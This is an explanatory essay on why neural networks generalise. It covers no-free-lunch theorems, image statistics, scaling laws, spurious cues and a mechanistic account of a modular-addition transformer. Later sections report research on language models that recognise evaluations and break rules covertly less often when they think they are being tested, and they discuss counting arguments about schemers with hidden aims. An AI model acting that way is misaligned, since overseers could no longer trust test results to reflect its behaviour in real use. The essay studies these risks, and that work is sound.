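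Simon and colleagues' best practical example is the learning rate. Under the older scaling, the best learning rate for a transformer falls as its layers get wider. Under the scaling that allows features to develop at infinite width, it stays nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small model and use it for a large one. Simon and colleagues concede that the infinite-width argument does not fully explain why this works at practical widths.

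The LessWrong author who wrote that the random-label experiment had killed deep learning theory complained in a discussion of that post that learning mechanics had become too modest to be interesting. Physicists before the Second World War knew what the sun was made of and how it produced energy, whereas deep learning theory has statistical regularities and a few simplified limits, but hardly any account of how training produces capable systems. The author wanted a new insight that separates such a theory from its predecessors, and thought singular learning theory at least had one in its treatment of redundant weights.

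Another participant replied that early physical theories also explained very little until enough of their parts had been worked out, and that the more recent infinite-width theories already differ in substance from the kernel picture. Reading more of that work led the critic to partly back down.

The criticism is fair when the question is why networks generalise, because a rule for choosing the learning rate can be correct and useful without identifying which functions training favours. Simon and colleagues say that a bias towards simple functions is probably an important part of the answer, but that researchers still have to show how training produces it. They would reply that showing this requires the detailed study of training they propose, and the dependence on starting weights suggests they are right.

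Within a family of architectures, test loss falls as a power law in the amount of data, the size of the network and the computation used for training. These relationships, called neural scaling laws, let developers forecast a large model's loss from the losses of smaller ones. But nobody can yet reliably calculate the exponents in advance for realistic networks. Most proposed explanations are based on regularities in the data, such as the number of dimensions in which the inputs really vary, though the architecture and optimiser may also affect the exponents.

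## Why the structure of the data matters

Whether a learner's inductive bias helps depends on the data. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, make this dependence precise.

### Averaging over every possible labelling

Suppose there are only four possible inputs, A, B, C and D, and the correct answer for each is yes or no. A learner sees that the answer is yes for A and B, and has to predict the answers for C and D. One learner extends the pattern and predicts yes for both, while a contrarian learner predicts no for both. Four sets of answers fit the training data:

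| Correct answers for C and D | Error of the learner that extends the pattern | Error of the contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0% | 100% |
| yes, no | 50% | 50% |
| no, yes | 50% | 50% |
| no, no | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A learner that predicted yes for C and no for D would also have an average error of 50%. This holds whatever the answers for A and B are, so every learner has an average error of 50% on the unseen inputs over all 16 possible labellings. The theorems extend this result to larger sets of inputs and to labels that are partly random.

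Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. If so, choosing the model with the lowest error on held-out data would be no better justified than choosing the one with the highest.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, reject this conclusion. Treating every labelling as equally likely amounts to tossing a coin for each unseen label. That assumption rules out learning from the start, and they find no good reason to make it. They do accept the weaker result that every fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some situation where another such rule does well.

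### Guarantees relative to a chosen model

Learning theory can prove some algorithms better than others even though no learner succeeds everywhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this is possible because many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, which can be a set of candidate functions that the user chooses. In Mitchell's example of Aldo and his water sport, the model is the list of 973 rules, and the algorithm picks the rule with the fewest training errors. With 1,000 independently drawn training days, its expected error is at most 5.9 percentage points above that of the best rule on the list, whatever Aldo's taste. By the same calculation, an algorithm that picked the rule with the most training errors would have an expected error at most 5.9 points below that of the worst rule.

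This does not contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels of a vast number of inputs are random coin tosses, every rule on a short list will have an error close to 50%, so it hardly matters which one the algorithm picks.

The user still has to justify the list. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) states that a model can never have an absolute justification, one that holds in every situation. This is a version of the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that learning from experience presupposes that nature is uniform, and that we cannot establish this without circular reasoning. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on later philosophers who reply that each inference relies on its own, more limited assumption. They concede that these assumptions also need justification, so the problem remains.

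Neural networks do not fully fit this account, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. The user chooses an architecture, but it can represent almost any function, so the choice expresses no definite assumption about the task. Much of the assumption depends on which functions gradient descent tends to find. Nobody could write down the assumptions about disease built into Deep Patient as a list of candidate rules and ask a doctor whether the list was reasonable.

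### Low complexity in real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) propose a much more general assumption in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Random data almost never have a short description. For a random string of bits, the chance that a program at least 20 bits shorter can produce it is at most about 1 in 500,000.

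Goldblum and colleagues tested whether real labels differ from random ones by using trained networks to compress them. Listing one of ten equally common categories directly takes about 3.3 bits, but if a network gives the correct label a probability of 1/2, encoding that label takes one bit. The compressed file also has to include the network. For two collections of photographs and most of the tables they tried, the whole file was still much shorter than a direct list of the labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were chosen at random.

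Goldblum and colleagues argue that networks share this preference for low complexity, which is why one kind of learner can succeed on many unrelated problems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think it implausible that machine learning relies on such a general assumption. But they ask how to justify using an algorithm, whereas Goldblum and colleagues want to explain why networks succeed. That explanation can appeal to a fact about the world that nobody could have proved in advance.

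Compressible labels are not random, but many different short programs may fit the same training data and make different predictions on new examples. A fuller explanation has to identify which regularities the data contain and why networks learn them.

### The statistics of photographs

In *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, the philosophers Batterman and Woodward (2025) try to explain why networks generalise on images from the structure of the images. They argue that classical theory cannot explain this because its worst-case guarantees have to hold for any distribution, however hard to learn. Photographs come from a much narrower range of distributions. Brightness changes little within an object and jumps at its edges, similar statistical patterns appear at every scale, and few pictures are ambiguous between, say, a cat and a dog.

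Their evidence about scale begins with photographs of trees, rocks and a stream that Ruderman and Bialek took in a New Jersey park. Ruderman and Bialek measured how strongly brightness varies at each spatial frequency k, which is high for fine detail and low for broad patches:

S(k) = A / k^(2 − η)

A reflects the overall contrast, and η was about 0.19. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the strength of the variation by about 3.5, for both broad patches and fine detail. Averaging the pixels in blocks of up to 32 by 32, which is like zooming out, did not change the shape of the contrast distribution. Even turning every pixel black or white changed η only to 0.20.

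Ruderman explained the pattern with an imaginary picture made of cardboard cut-outs. Each has a random shape and shade of grey, and they land at random on a flat surface, so some cover parts of others. Two pixels have related brightness only if they belong to the same cut-out. If the cut-outs have a suitable mixture of sizes, the chance that two pixels share one falls as a power of the distance between them, which produces the scaling law. The pixel statistics would then follow from the fact that scenes consist of separate objects with a wide range of apparent sizes.

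Comparing pixels two at a time can help find the boundaries between objects, but Batterman and Woodward argue that telling a dog from a cat takes higher-order correlations, which involve three or more pixels at once. For example, suppose three pixels can each be bright (+1) or dark (−1). In one category, the number of bright pixels is always odd, and in the other it is always even. All the patterns within a category are equally common. In both categories, each pixel is bright half the time and any two pixels match half the time. The categories differ only in the product of all three values, which is +1 in the first and −1 in the second.

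Batterman and Woodward also report a test on handwritten digits, which measured how often pixels at fixed distances from each other are all white. Plots based on three pixels distinguished digits, such as sevens and fours, visibly better than plots based on two. The images therefore contain useful higher-order information, but this test does not show that networks use it.

### What networks learn first

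Batterman and Woodward cite work by Refinetti and colleagues as evidence that networks use the structure of their data. Refinetti and colleagues propose a distributional simplicity bias, in which a network early in training distinguishes categories by the average values of their inputs. It then begins to use variances and correlations between pairs of input values, and only later higher-order correlations.

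Refinetti and colleagues' simplest example is a single node that separates two rectangular clouds of points with a straight line. The line first turns to separate the centres of the clouds, then adjusts to how widely the points spread in each direction. Third-order statistics make no difference because the clouds are symmetrical, but fourth-order statistics bring the line closer to the best position. They also trained several kinds of network on artificial versions of CIFAR images. The artificial images match the averages and pairwise correlations of the real ones, and some match higher-order statistics too. Batterman and Woodward call the results somewhat preliminary, but think they support the same order of learning.

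Batterman and Woodward also cite studies of whole datasets and of networks' weights. In several image collections, the strength of successive directions of variation falls as a power law. During training, the weights become strongly correlated with one another, which they take as a sign that networks learn the structure of the data. This evidence is weaker because it concerns only pairwise correlations, and artificial data with no higher-order structure can follow the same power law.

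Even with firm evidence about the order of learning, the account would still need to explain why training favours correlations that hold beyond the sample. A 28-by-28 image contains about 80 million sets of three pixels. If none of their correlations really differed between two digits, about 5,000 would still appear to differ by more than four standard errors in a typical training sample. A network could use these chance differences to fit its training images, but they would not help it classify new ones.

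### Photographs and tables

If networks do well on images because they tend to learn functions that suit images, they should do less well on data without the structure of images. Tables are a natural test because neighbouring columns, such as a customer's age and postcode, need not be related, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness. Batterman and Woodward report that networks do considerably worse on tables, and worse than methods based on decision trees.

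The comparisons they cite for this are mostly from 2022 and so describe the networks of that time. A newer network that outperformed decision trees would not necessarily count against their argument, since its design or training might have biased it toward solutions that suit tabular data.

An experiment by Goldblum and colleagues is harder to reconcile with an explanation based only on images. They turned each row of a table into an image by making every column a pixel, then trained small convolutional networks on these images for tasks such as predicting flight delays. The networks predicted well, although their architecture assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. Compression bounds came close to the test error, which supports the idea that the networks generalised because of a general preference for simple functions.

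Both findings can be correct. A general preference for simplicity may be enough for good predictions, while the best predictions require a learner suited to the kind of data. Sullivan's main example, Deep Patient, used medical records, which resemble tables more than photographs, so smooth regions and sharp edges cannot explain why it predicted disease in new patients. An explanation would have to identify regularities in the records, which reflect doctors' habits as well as patients' diseases.

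### Whether the data add anything to capacity

A referee of Batterman and Woodward's paper suggested that their account might be classical theory restated in different terms. If training favours smooth functions, one could say the network has a smaller effective hypothesis class, and that this explains why it generalises.

Batterman and Woodward reply with the random-label result. The network has the same capacity and inductive biases whether its labels are true or random, but it predicts well only after training on true labels, so the difference must come from the data.

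This reply works against any class that can be defined without looking at the labels. A critic could instead define the class as the functions that training reaches on true labels. But that definition already contains information about the data, and the critic would still have to explain which property of true labels leads training to those functions.

Batterman and Woodward add that some helpful features of data are not restrictions on functions. Suppose the inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, the correct boundary between two categories is 0.5, and a learner places it at 0.45. If the inputs are evenly spread, the learner misclassifies 5% of them. If only 1% of the inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, evenly spread within that range, it misclassifies 0.25%. The hypothesis class, the correct function and the learned function are the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from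 the distribution of the inputs.

The structure of the data is not enough by itself either. The program that memorises images fails on new ones even when it trains on the same smooth, richly correlated photographs as a network. Which structure helps also depends on the architecture. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way breaks up smooth regions and edges but preserves all the correlations, because the same pixels still vary together. A plain network with random starting weights has no information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well from the rearranged images.

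In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, plain networks did much better than guessing but worse than convolutional networks. The spatial arrangement of the pixels cannot explain the plain networks' success, though it may explain much of the convolutional networks' advantage. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to describe how the learner suits the data.

### The dimension of the data and scaling laws

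The structure of the data may also determine how quickly larger networks and datasets reduce the error. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose a formula for how the loss L falls as the number of weights N grows, when data are plentiful:

L ∝ N^(−α), with α ≈ 4/d

The intrinsic dimension d is the number of quantities needed to describe how nearby examples differ. For example, pictures of a coin on a table may each have thousands of pixels, but if the coin only slides and turns, d is 3, because two numbers give its position and one gives its angle.

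The formula follows from a simple picture in which a network divides the data into about N small regions and uses a straight-line approximation in each. The width of a region is then proportional to N^(−1/d), just as dividing a square into 100 equal squares makes each one a tenth as wide. For a smooth function, the error of a straight-line approximation grows with the square of the width, so the squared error grows with the fourth power of the width, which gives N^(−4/d). This derivation assumes that the correct function is smooth and that the network approximates it well between training examples, so it explains how fast the error falls but not why networks generalise at all.

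Bahri and colleagues, in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), apply similar reasoning to the number of training examples. They call this case resolution-limited, because the loss depends on how finely the examples, or the weights, cover the data. The dimension makes an enormous difference:

| Intrinsic dimension d | Exponent 4/d | Increase in data needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2 times |
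| 8 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40 | 0.1 | About 1,000 times |
| 80 | 0.05 | About a million times |

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) cites exponents of roughly 0.05 to 0.1 for language models, which would correspond to 40 to 80 dimensions.

Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the formula on artificial tasks in which a random network supplied the correct answers, so they could vary the dimension and measure the exponent separately. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) uses the formula in reverse on real data, inferring from a measured exponent of about 0.54 that the chemical data have a low dimension. But the general version of the formula gives only a lower limit on the dimension, here about 7.4. A dimension calculated from the exponent also cannot be used to test whether dimension determines the exponent.

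Particle physics allows a better test because physicists know the dimension of the data, d, before they train anything. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) considers networks that learn to calculate quantities describing particle collisions. If a collision produces n particles, the data have 3n − 4 dimensions, so with five particles d is 11 and the predicted exponent is about 0.36. According to the paper, the actual exponent should be higher, because networks can capture some of the curvature that a straight-line approximation misses.

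Some tasks have no meaningful dimension. One is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) finds that standard methods still return a plausible dimension for this task. The fitted exponent also changes by about half as the modulus (12 on a clock) changes, although the theory gives no reason to expect this.

Researchers also disagree about whether the data determine the exponents. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) links the exponents for language models to two properties of language. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that the exponents come from general features of the architecture and task, such as the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Details of the data would then change only the coefficients. Better data might, for example,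 halve the loss at every dataset size without making it fall any faster as the dataset grew. The paper acknowledges that this hypothesis still needs full verification.

Power laws can appear in the loss even when the data contain no obvious power law, for instance when networks learn random walks on a graph. This suggests that the data are not their only source. But researchers have made the loss fall faster than a power law by carefully selecting the training examples. Since this changes the distribution of the training data, it does not directly refute a hypothesis about fixed distributions, but it shows that choosing different data can change more than the power law's coefficient.

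## Accurate networks that rely on the wrong cues

A spurious cue is an input feature that predicts the label in the available data but not in other settings of interest. A network that learns one can do well on test images from the same source as its training data and fail elsewhere. The failure results from distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that the training and test data come from and the one that later data come from. Nearly all the guarantees discussed so far rely on the i.i.d. assumption, which rules out distribution shift.

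### One network at two hospitals

Suppose a hospital scans patients for a lung disease that half of them have. It sends most of the sick patients to a portable scanner, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The mark matches the diagnosis for 98% of patients, and a network trained on 50,000 of these images learns to classify a patient as sick whenever the mark appears. A second hospital uses its portable scanner for whoever is next in the queue, so the mark matches the diagnosis for only 50% of patients.

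The network makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 new images from the first hospital. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 2.3% for its population error. If the rule about the mark takes 100 bits to describe, a compression bound limits the gap between training error and population error to 2.7 percentage points. Both guarantees are correct for the first hospital, but the same network is wrong about half the patients at the second.

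Now compare it with a network that examines the lung itself and makes 5% errors at either hospital.

| | Network that reads the mark | Network that reads the lung |
|---|---|---|
| Error at the first hospital | 2% | 5% |
| Error at the second hospital | 50% | 5% |
| Error on an equal mix of patients | 26% | 5% |

Engineers with data from only the first hospital would choose the wrong network, because its training and test errors are both lower. A preference for simple functions would probably not help, since a rule about one mark is simpler than a rule about lung disease. The network that reads the lung is the better choice overall once more than about 6% of patients come from the second hospital.

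A simple theorem does cover distribution shift. If D is the old distribution and D′ the new one, then:

R(f) on D′ ≤ R(f) on D + d(D, D′)

Here d(D, D′) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one event. The theorem holds because a mistake by the network is an event, so its probability can't differ between the two distributions by more than d. In the example, the event "the mark matches the diagnosis" has a probability of 98% at one hospital and 50% at the other. The distance is therefore at least 0.48, and the upper bound on the error at the second hospital is at least 50%. The bound correctly allows for a high error, but only someone who already knows how the mark and the diagnosis are related at the second hospital can work this out. Anyone with the labelled images needed to learn that relationship could test the network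 on them instead.

### What "worst case" means in a generalisation bound

Räz and Beisbart hope that theory can help with spurious cues. They suggest that a network that provably generalises well "even in the worst case" would probably not, for the most part, rely on spurious correlations. The network that relies only on the mark is a counterexample, because the compression bound holds for it.

To see what went wrong, it helps to write out a typical uniform convergence bound in full:

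For every distribution D, with probability at least 1 − δ over samples of n examples from D, every function h in the class satisfies R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + ε, where R(h) is measured on D.

The bound holds for every distribution D, every function in the class and nearly all samples, but the training sample is drawn from the same D on which the error is measured. It therefore covers a network trained and used at the same hospital, but not one trained at the first hospital and used at the second.

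The worst case doesn't range over inputs either, because population error is an average. A network with 2% error can misdiagnose every member of a group that makes up 2% of patients. This happens at the first hospital, where the network is wrong about every patient with a misleading mark and right about everyone else.

Räz and Beisbart need a different guarantee, that a trained network's error will be low in every setting in a specified set. The set can't include all possible distributions, because a network that misreads even one possible image would have an error of 100% at an imaginary hospital where every patient produced that image. So someone has to decide which settings matter, and deciding well requires knowing how hospitals differ.

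Their suggestion is sound if the data are suitable. On an equal mix of patients from both hospitals, reading the mark gives an error of 26%, so a proof that a network's error is below 6% would show that it doesn't rely mainly on the mark. An ordinary test score on the same mix would show this too. In both cases, the data from the second hospital expose the cue, and other cues might hold at both hospitals but fail at a third. Räz and Beisbart also allow such theorems to include assumptions about the data distribution. A strong enough assumption could exclude the mark, but it would need supporting evidence.

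### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

Räz and Beisbart cite a real network that predicts well for the wrong reasons, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, a large project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.

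The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use, because a different, rule-based model had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. This was true of the patients in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate fell below the average. A hospital that used the rule to turn asthmatics away would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

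| Model | Evidence that it linked asthma to lower risk |
|---|---|
| Rule-based system, 1990s | An explicit rule |
| Logistic regression, 1990s | A negative weight on asthma |
| GA2M, 2015 | A separate asthma term that lowers the risk score |
| Neural networks, 1990s | Inference from the other models |

The GA2M (a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions) computes a separate effect for each feature and for a few pairs of features and adds these effects together, so doctors can plot and change each one. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients from the same project, and it was slightly more accurate than logistic regression on the 4,352 test patients.

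Räz and Beisbart present the case as an example of a deep neural network, but the direct evidence concerns the other three models. Caruana and colleagues write of the networks only that "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In *Transparent ML*, the slides for a later talk, Caruana (2017) wrote more cautiously that the network "probably did". The inference is reasonable, since the networks learned from the same kind of records and those records contained the pattern. One could test it by changing only the asthma entry in a patient's record and checking whether the predicted risk fell.

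The GA2M also linked chest pain and chronic lung disease to lower risk, perhaps because these patients got earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk abstract, expresses the belief that the 1990s network had learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew this at the time because the rule-based system had no rules about either condition. The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by removing that feature, but they rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing.

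The shift in the pneumonia case is subtler than the one involving the scanner mark, because it can happen within a single hospital. A test on held-out patients correctly measures how well a model predicts deaths under the usual care. Once doctors use the model to decide who gets that care, its predictions change the outcomes it was meant to predict. A more accurate network would not have been safer for asthmatics, because it would have predicted their low death rate more precisely.

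The GA2M also assigned a lower risk to patients who had not been tested for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble. Caruana and colleagues take this to mean that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. Sullivan suspects something similar of Deep Patient.

### Fifty networks with the same test score

For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of the neural network ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number used to generate the random choices in training. Average accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then ran a stress test, which uses data chosen to probe a particular weakness. On pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7%, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4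 points.

Chance in the choice of test images can't explain this spread, because with 10,000 images it would make a network's measured accuracy vary by only about 0.4 points. The networks must have learned functions that were almost equally accurate on clear photographs but differed on pixelated ones. An engineer choosing among them by ordinary test scores would have had no reason to prefer the networks that handled pixelation better.

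D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They distinguish this from a structural mismatch between the training data and later use. The two-hospital example is a structural mismatch, because reading the mark is the better strategy at the first hospital. If the mark matched the diagnosis there only 95% of the time, both networks would have an error of 5%. Training could then return either one, perhaps depending on the random seed.

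The same paper reports underspecification in practical applications. Networks that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina scored similarly on ordinary test images but differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. Versions of BERT, a 2018 language model, differed in how far they relied on gender-based shortcuts. The paper also describes an earlier network that classified skin lesions partly by a spurious cue, the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. Like the tests ordered for Deep Patient's patients, the ink recorded a doctor's judgement and was not itself a sign of the disease.

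The 50 ResNets had the same architecture, training data and training algorithm, so a bound calculated only from these would be the same for all of them. A bound based on the trained weights might differ between networks, but it would still cover only their error on ordinary ImageNet photographs. An explanation of why such networks generalise would apply equally to the networks that handled pixelation best and worst. Stress tests can reveal differences between the networks, but only if someone thinks to test for the relevant weakness.

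### Models that recognise tests

A language model can rely on differences between tests and real use as a cue. Test questions may have a tidy format or an artificial scenario that real requests lack, and the model can respond to these features as it does to any others in its input.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which came from evaluations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.5 expected from guessing and 0.92 for the human comparison group. Such recognition can affect a test score only if it changes what the model does, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it does. The models they studied covertly broke rules less often when their written reasoning described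 a task as a test, and more often when the researchers reduced this awareness.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it treats 80% of test tasks and 10% of real ones as tests, it will break the rule in 2% of test tasks and 9% of real ones. More test tasks of the same kind would only narrow the interval around 2%, even though the rate in real use is 9%. Developers can reduce this error by making tests harder to tell from real use, but they then have to show that they have succeeded.

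### Counting arguments about hidden aims

Some AI safety researchers worry about a more extreme version of this problem, in which a system they call a schemer behaves well throughout training because doing so serves some other aim. In a 2023 report, Joe Carlsmith discussed a counting argument for expecting schemers. A system without a hidden aim needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour in training would help it reach that goal later. There are therefore "more" schemers that do well in training, the argument goes, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith favours a weaker version, that we should take the possibility of a schemer seriously because there are many ways to end up with one.

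Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody. A network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs, so there are "more" networks that overfit. By the same reasoning, training should produce one that overfits, but it usually doesn't.

Their example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from pairs to sums has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 examples. A function drawn uniformly from those that fit all 992 would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, but the trained network generalised to new problems. An inability to overfit does not explain this. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately produced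 badly overfitted networks and found them close in weight space to networks that generalise well.

They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a blog post from May 2026, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if its two endpoints are picked at random, 1/2 if it is drawn at right angles to a radius through a random point on that radius, and 1/4 if its midpoint is picked at random within the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the line, and the same is true of a "random" network or a "random" goal.

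In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, several people, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, objected that one should count the settings of the weights, or the programs, that produce each function, which the parody doesn't do. Suppose a network's weights take up 1,000 bits, of which addition needs 100 and storing the training answers needs 600. The remaining bits can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings add correctly and 2⁴⁰⁰ memorise. A random setting is therefore 2⁵⁰⁰ times as likely to add correctly as to memorise, even though the memorising settings may compute an enormous number of different functions and the settings that add correctly compute only one. The same effect makes random weights more likely to produce simple functions, and it allows a counting argument to predict generalisation.

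If this correction is right, the argument about schemers can still be made, but it requires knowing how many bits each kind of system needs. One commenter argued that leaving a system's goal to chance takes fewer bits than specifying a helpful one. A schemer also needs bits for the machinery to plan and to conceal its plans, but the commenter replied that any very capable system would have that machinery anyway. Nobody can yet measure these bit counts for a real network.

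*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* accepts that counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the count reflects how training works. In the discussion, one reader objected that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of the total under almost any way of counting. The author replied by comparing this to counting the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Very few of those animals would have legs, but evolution produces legs easily. The comparison shows that a tiny fraction can be a likely outcome if the selection process favours it, but not whether training favours friendly goals.

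The discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay also covered an experiment that gives some evidence for each side. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the system learned to collect it. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those levels, so an argument that counted them all equally would have predicted failure. But in the original version, the system did well in training and on new levels of the same kind while following the wrong rule.

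That result exposes a gap in the parody. A schemer would resemble the network that relies on the scanner mark more than one that memorises its training data, because it would also do well on new tests that resemble its training. The evidence that networks rarely overfit badly comes from such tests. It refutes the idea that training picks uniformly among the functions that fit the data, but it can't show which of two rules training will favour when both fit the data and pass the test. Carlsmith made the related point in his reply that inferring the absence of schemers from the absence of overfitting requires identifying what training favours and showing that schemers lack it.

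Belrose and Pope briefly propose some candidates. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it was no longer in a test. They put the probability that schemers will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. A general preference for smooth functions can't support nearly that much confidence, because language models already behave differently when they recognise a test. A model could do this without a hidden aim, for example by learning from its training data that people expect more caution in situations that look like tests.

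## Explaining why one particular network generalises

An explanation that applies to every network of a kind can't show whether a particular network relies on a scanner mark or on the lung itself. Batterman and Woodward accept that their own explanation has this limit. They write that the features of networks that make it possible to learn the structure of images are very different from the reasons why one network, trained in a certain way, makes the decisions it does. They also doubt that explaining one network's decisions would automatically show why networks in general do so well.

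Medicine has a similar gap. Even if a trial shows that a vaccine prevents 95% of infections and immunologists know how it works, they may not know why a particular vaccinated person stayed healthy, since she may never have been exposed to the virus.

### Why capacity doesn't settle a single case

In *Generalization in Deep Learning*, Kawaguchi, Bengio and Kaelbling begin by pointing out that the generalisation gap, by definition, depends only on the distribution, the training set and the trained function, so the other functions that the architecture could have computed do not affect it.

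If a digit-recognition network has a generalisation gap of 1.9 percentage points, a proof that its architecture can fit any labelling of the training images doesn't change that gap.

This is compatible with the capacity theorems, which don't imply that a large class must lead to a large gap. To prove that large classes can fail, theorists constructed distributions on which learning goes badly, and CIFAR-10 need not resemble any of these. As Kawaguchi and colleagues note, theory usually concerns a whole set of possible problems, while an experiment on CIFAR-10 concerns only one of them. A condition that is necessary for success across the whole set may be unnecessary for that one problem.

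The argument resolves the apparent paradox in the random-label experiment, but capacity still affects what we can infer from the training error, even though it doesn't determine the gap. In the example of the 1,024 random programs, the selected program's population error is 50% however many others were tried, but the number tried affects how far we should trust its perfect training score.

Kawaguchi and colleagues want a theory of the gap that uses only the distribution, the training set and the trained function. For squared error they derive an exact formula. In the simplest case, a model with one weight w predicts wx for an input x, and the correct answer is y:

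gap = w² × Δ(x²) − 2w × Δ(xy) + Δ(y²)

Here Δ means the population average minus the training-set average. Suppose w is 3, and the population averages of x², xy and y² exceed the training averages by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.15. The gap is 0.18 − 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.09. The formula has the same form for a deep ReLU network, but w and x become lists. w lists the product of the weights along each route from input to output, and x lists the input values that reach the output along those routes.

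According to the formula, a network with large weights can still have a small gap if the training averages match the population averages closely enough. But nobody can observe the population averages, so the formula can't certify that a network generalises. It also holds for a network that has memorised its training data, where it correctly gives a large gap. To explain why a particular network has a small gap, one would still have to say why its averages match, and that requires knowing what its weights compute.

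Kawaguchi and colleagues also suggest that networks generalise partly because engineers use a validation set to search for good ones. With 10,000 validation images, an engineer could choose among a billion candidate networks and have 90% confidence that the chosen network's population error is at most 6.94 percentage points above its validation error. This selection may explain why the networks in use generalise well, but it doesn't explain why any particular one does.

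### Addition on a circle

The best-known explanation of a single network's success is for a small transformer that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it on modular addition of numbers from 0 to 112, where sums wrap around at 113, so 70 + 60 = 17. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

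There are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them and tested it on all the rest, so they could measure its population error directly instead of estimating it. The network was a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU nodes. Attention heads combine information from different positions in the input.

The network treats numbers as positions on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each number a corresponds to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding two angles, and the wrapping-around takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the starting point. The algorithm has four steps:

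1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb.
2. Combine them to get the cosine and sine of w(a + b). For example, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
4. Add up the scores for several frequencies and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which here happens only for the correct answer. But with a single frequency, the best wrong answer would score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. The network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that scores high at some frequencies scores low at others.

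This explains how the network can add pairs it has never seen. Each number appears in about 68 training pairs, which give plenty of information about its position on each circle. Once every number is in the right place, the same four steps work for any pair, whereas a stored table of training answers would cover only the training pairs.

### Evidence from changing the network

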